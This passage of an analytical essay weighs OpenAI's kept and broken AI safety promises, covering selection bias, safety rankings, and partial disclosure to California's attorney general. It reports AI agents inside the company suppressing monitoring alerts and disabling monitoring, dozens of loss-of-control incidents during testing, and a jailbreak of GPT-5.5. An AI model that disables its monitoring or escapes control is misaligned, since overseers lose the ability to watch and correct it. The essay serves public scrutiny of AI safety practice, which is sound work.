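The argument also assumes that a company that keeps cheap promises will keep costly ones. An invented example shows why this is doubtful. Suppose a company is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable company keeps 95% of its cheap promises and an opportunistic one 90%, since breaking them would bring bad publicity for little gain. When a promise is costly, the reliable company keeps it 80% of the time and the opportunistic one only 20%. If the company keeps ten cheap promises, the odds that it is reliable rise from 1 to:

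(0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72

This raises the probability that the company is reliable from 50% to 63%. If it then breaks one promise that is hard to keep, the probability falls to 30%. It would have to keep 26 easy promises to offset that breach. Other numbers would give a different total, but the reasoning holds whenever reliable and unreliable companies would both keep the easy promises.

One could reasonably reply that keeping easy promises can help a company keep harder ones. OpenAI needs staff who can test a model and write up the results in time to publish a system card on launch day, and it needs the same staff to decide whether a model is High or Critical. The weekly meetings with UK AISI improved the safeguards that OpenAI later relied on to release ChatGPT Agent. On this view, keeping the easy promises prepared OpenAI to keep harder ones, and the restrictions on Astra in August 2026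 are evidence that this worked.

But the Astra restrictions are a single case, and they followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment was also expensive, and OpenAI reportedly did not keep it. There are too few expensive promises to show whether OpenAI tends to keep them.

Judging OpenAI's whole record by the promises outsiders can check also assumes that those promises are a fair sample. They may not be, because OpenAI wrote most of its promises itself and was most precise where precision constrained it little. For example, it promised to publish a system card with each frontier model, and anyone can check whether it did. Its promises on computing power for Superalignment and on security are harder for outsiders to check, and the rule at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex was open to dispute.

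A list of demonstrably kept promises will contain many promises to publish and few promises about security, because publishing leaves public evidence, while good security depends partly on secrecy and is hard to check. OpenAI's success with system cards is therefore little evidence of how well it guards its model weights. OpenAI need not have planned this imbalance.

The list of broken promises is skewed as well. Journalists investigate secret exit agreements but don't report each system card that appears on schedule, and unhappy former employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. OpenAI also did not choose the wording of every promise alone, since governments helped shape the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the agreement with Bonta. It did fairly well on these, although many of the White House pledges were vague and Bonta could enforce his agreement.

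A company can rank above its rivals and still not be safe enough. OpenAI came second out of nine in the index, yet the Future of Life Institute concluded that even the strongest companies were far from adequate. How much protection a dangerous model needs depends on what the model can do, regardless of how careless its developer's competitors are. Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI could even become less safe without losing its place.

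Rankings are still useful for choosing between companies. A government choosing a developer to work with, or a business choosing a model to buy, has good reason to prefer OpenAI to xAI, which received an F. Safety would hardly improve if customers left OpenAI over its broken promises for a company that had made no promises.

The best case for letting kept promises offset broken ones is that counting only breaches gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Until 2026 most of OpenAI's promises were voluntary, and it could have avoided breaking any by making none. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also received an F, have published no safety framework and so cannot violate one. A fair assessment should give OpenAI some credit for the range of its promises and for the large share it appears to have kept.

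The best argument against letting kept promises offset broken ones is that people need safety promises most when keeping them would hurt the company's business. OpenAI's pledge to halt work on a Critical model has no value if the company abandons it when a competitor is about to overtake OpenAI, however many reports it has published on time. Publishing system cards on time also could not make up for some failures, such as a model helping someone cause an epidemic.

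I can't defend the general argument against these objections, but a narrower version holds up. OpenAI's record gives people good reason to expect the next system card on launch day and to expect that government testers will see the next major model. It gives them much weaker reason to expect that OpenAI will accept a long delay when nothing has recently gone wrong.

### Credit for imperfect disclosure

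Another argument for leniency is that if outsiders criticise a company for every flaw it discloses, the company may disclose less, and its more secretive rivals will look better than they are.

OpenAI has some grounds for this complaint. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only OpenAI explained how the timing of outside tests related to its own staff's use of a model. It acknowledged that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to evaluate risks before broad internal use. The advice was sound, but companies that had said nothing escaped that criticism. Bonta likewise used OpenAI's own publications against it. According to Boone, he cited an October 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

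The scoring systems reward disclosure to some extent. OpenAI's best grade in the index was for information sharing, and Wang and colleagues gave no points for undisclosed good conduct. The grades in the index's previous edition were poor, but Cumming (2025) still called the companies' participation in the survey "a win for transparency" in the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

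But a company can also mislead people by disclosing only part of what it knows. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. Even so, readers who relied on its public reports would have greatly underestimated how often it lost control. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

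The argument for leniency is weaker where companies can no longer lawfully stay silent, as in California since January 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of its models. Criticising a company for omitting a legally required report is unlikely to encourage it to stay silent, because it could be fined for doing so.

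It makes sense to judge what a company discloses separately from what it did. OpenAI deserves full credit for disclosing UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix, but this does not excuse releasing the model when it did. It deserves much less credit for openness about the incidents it acknowledged only to Bonta's investigators, because by then it was answering a subpoena.
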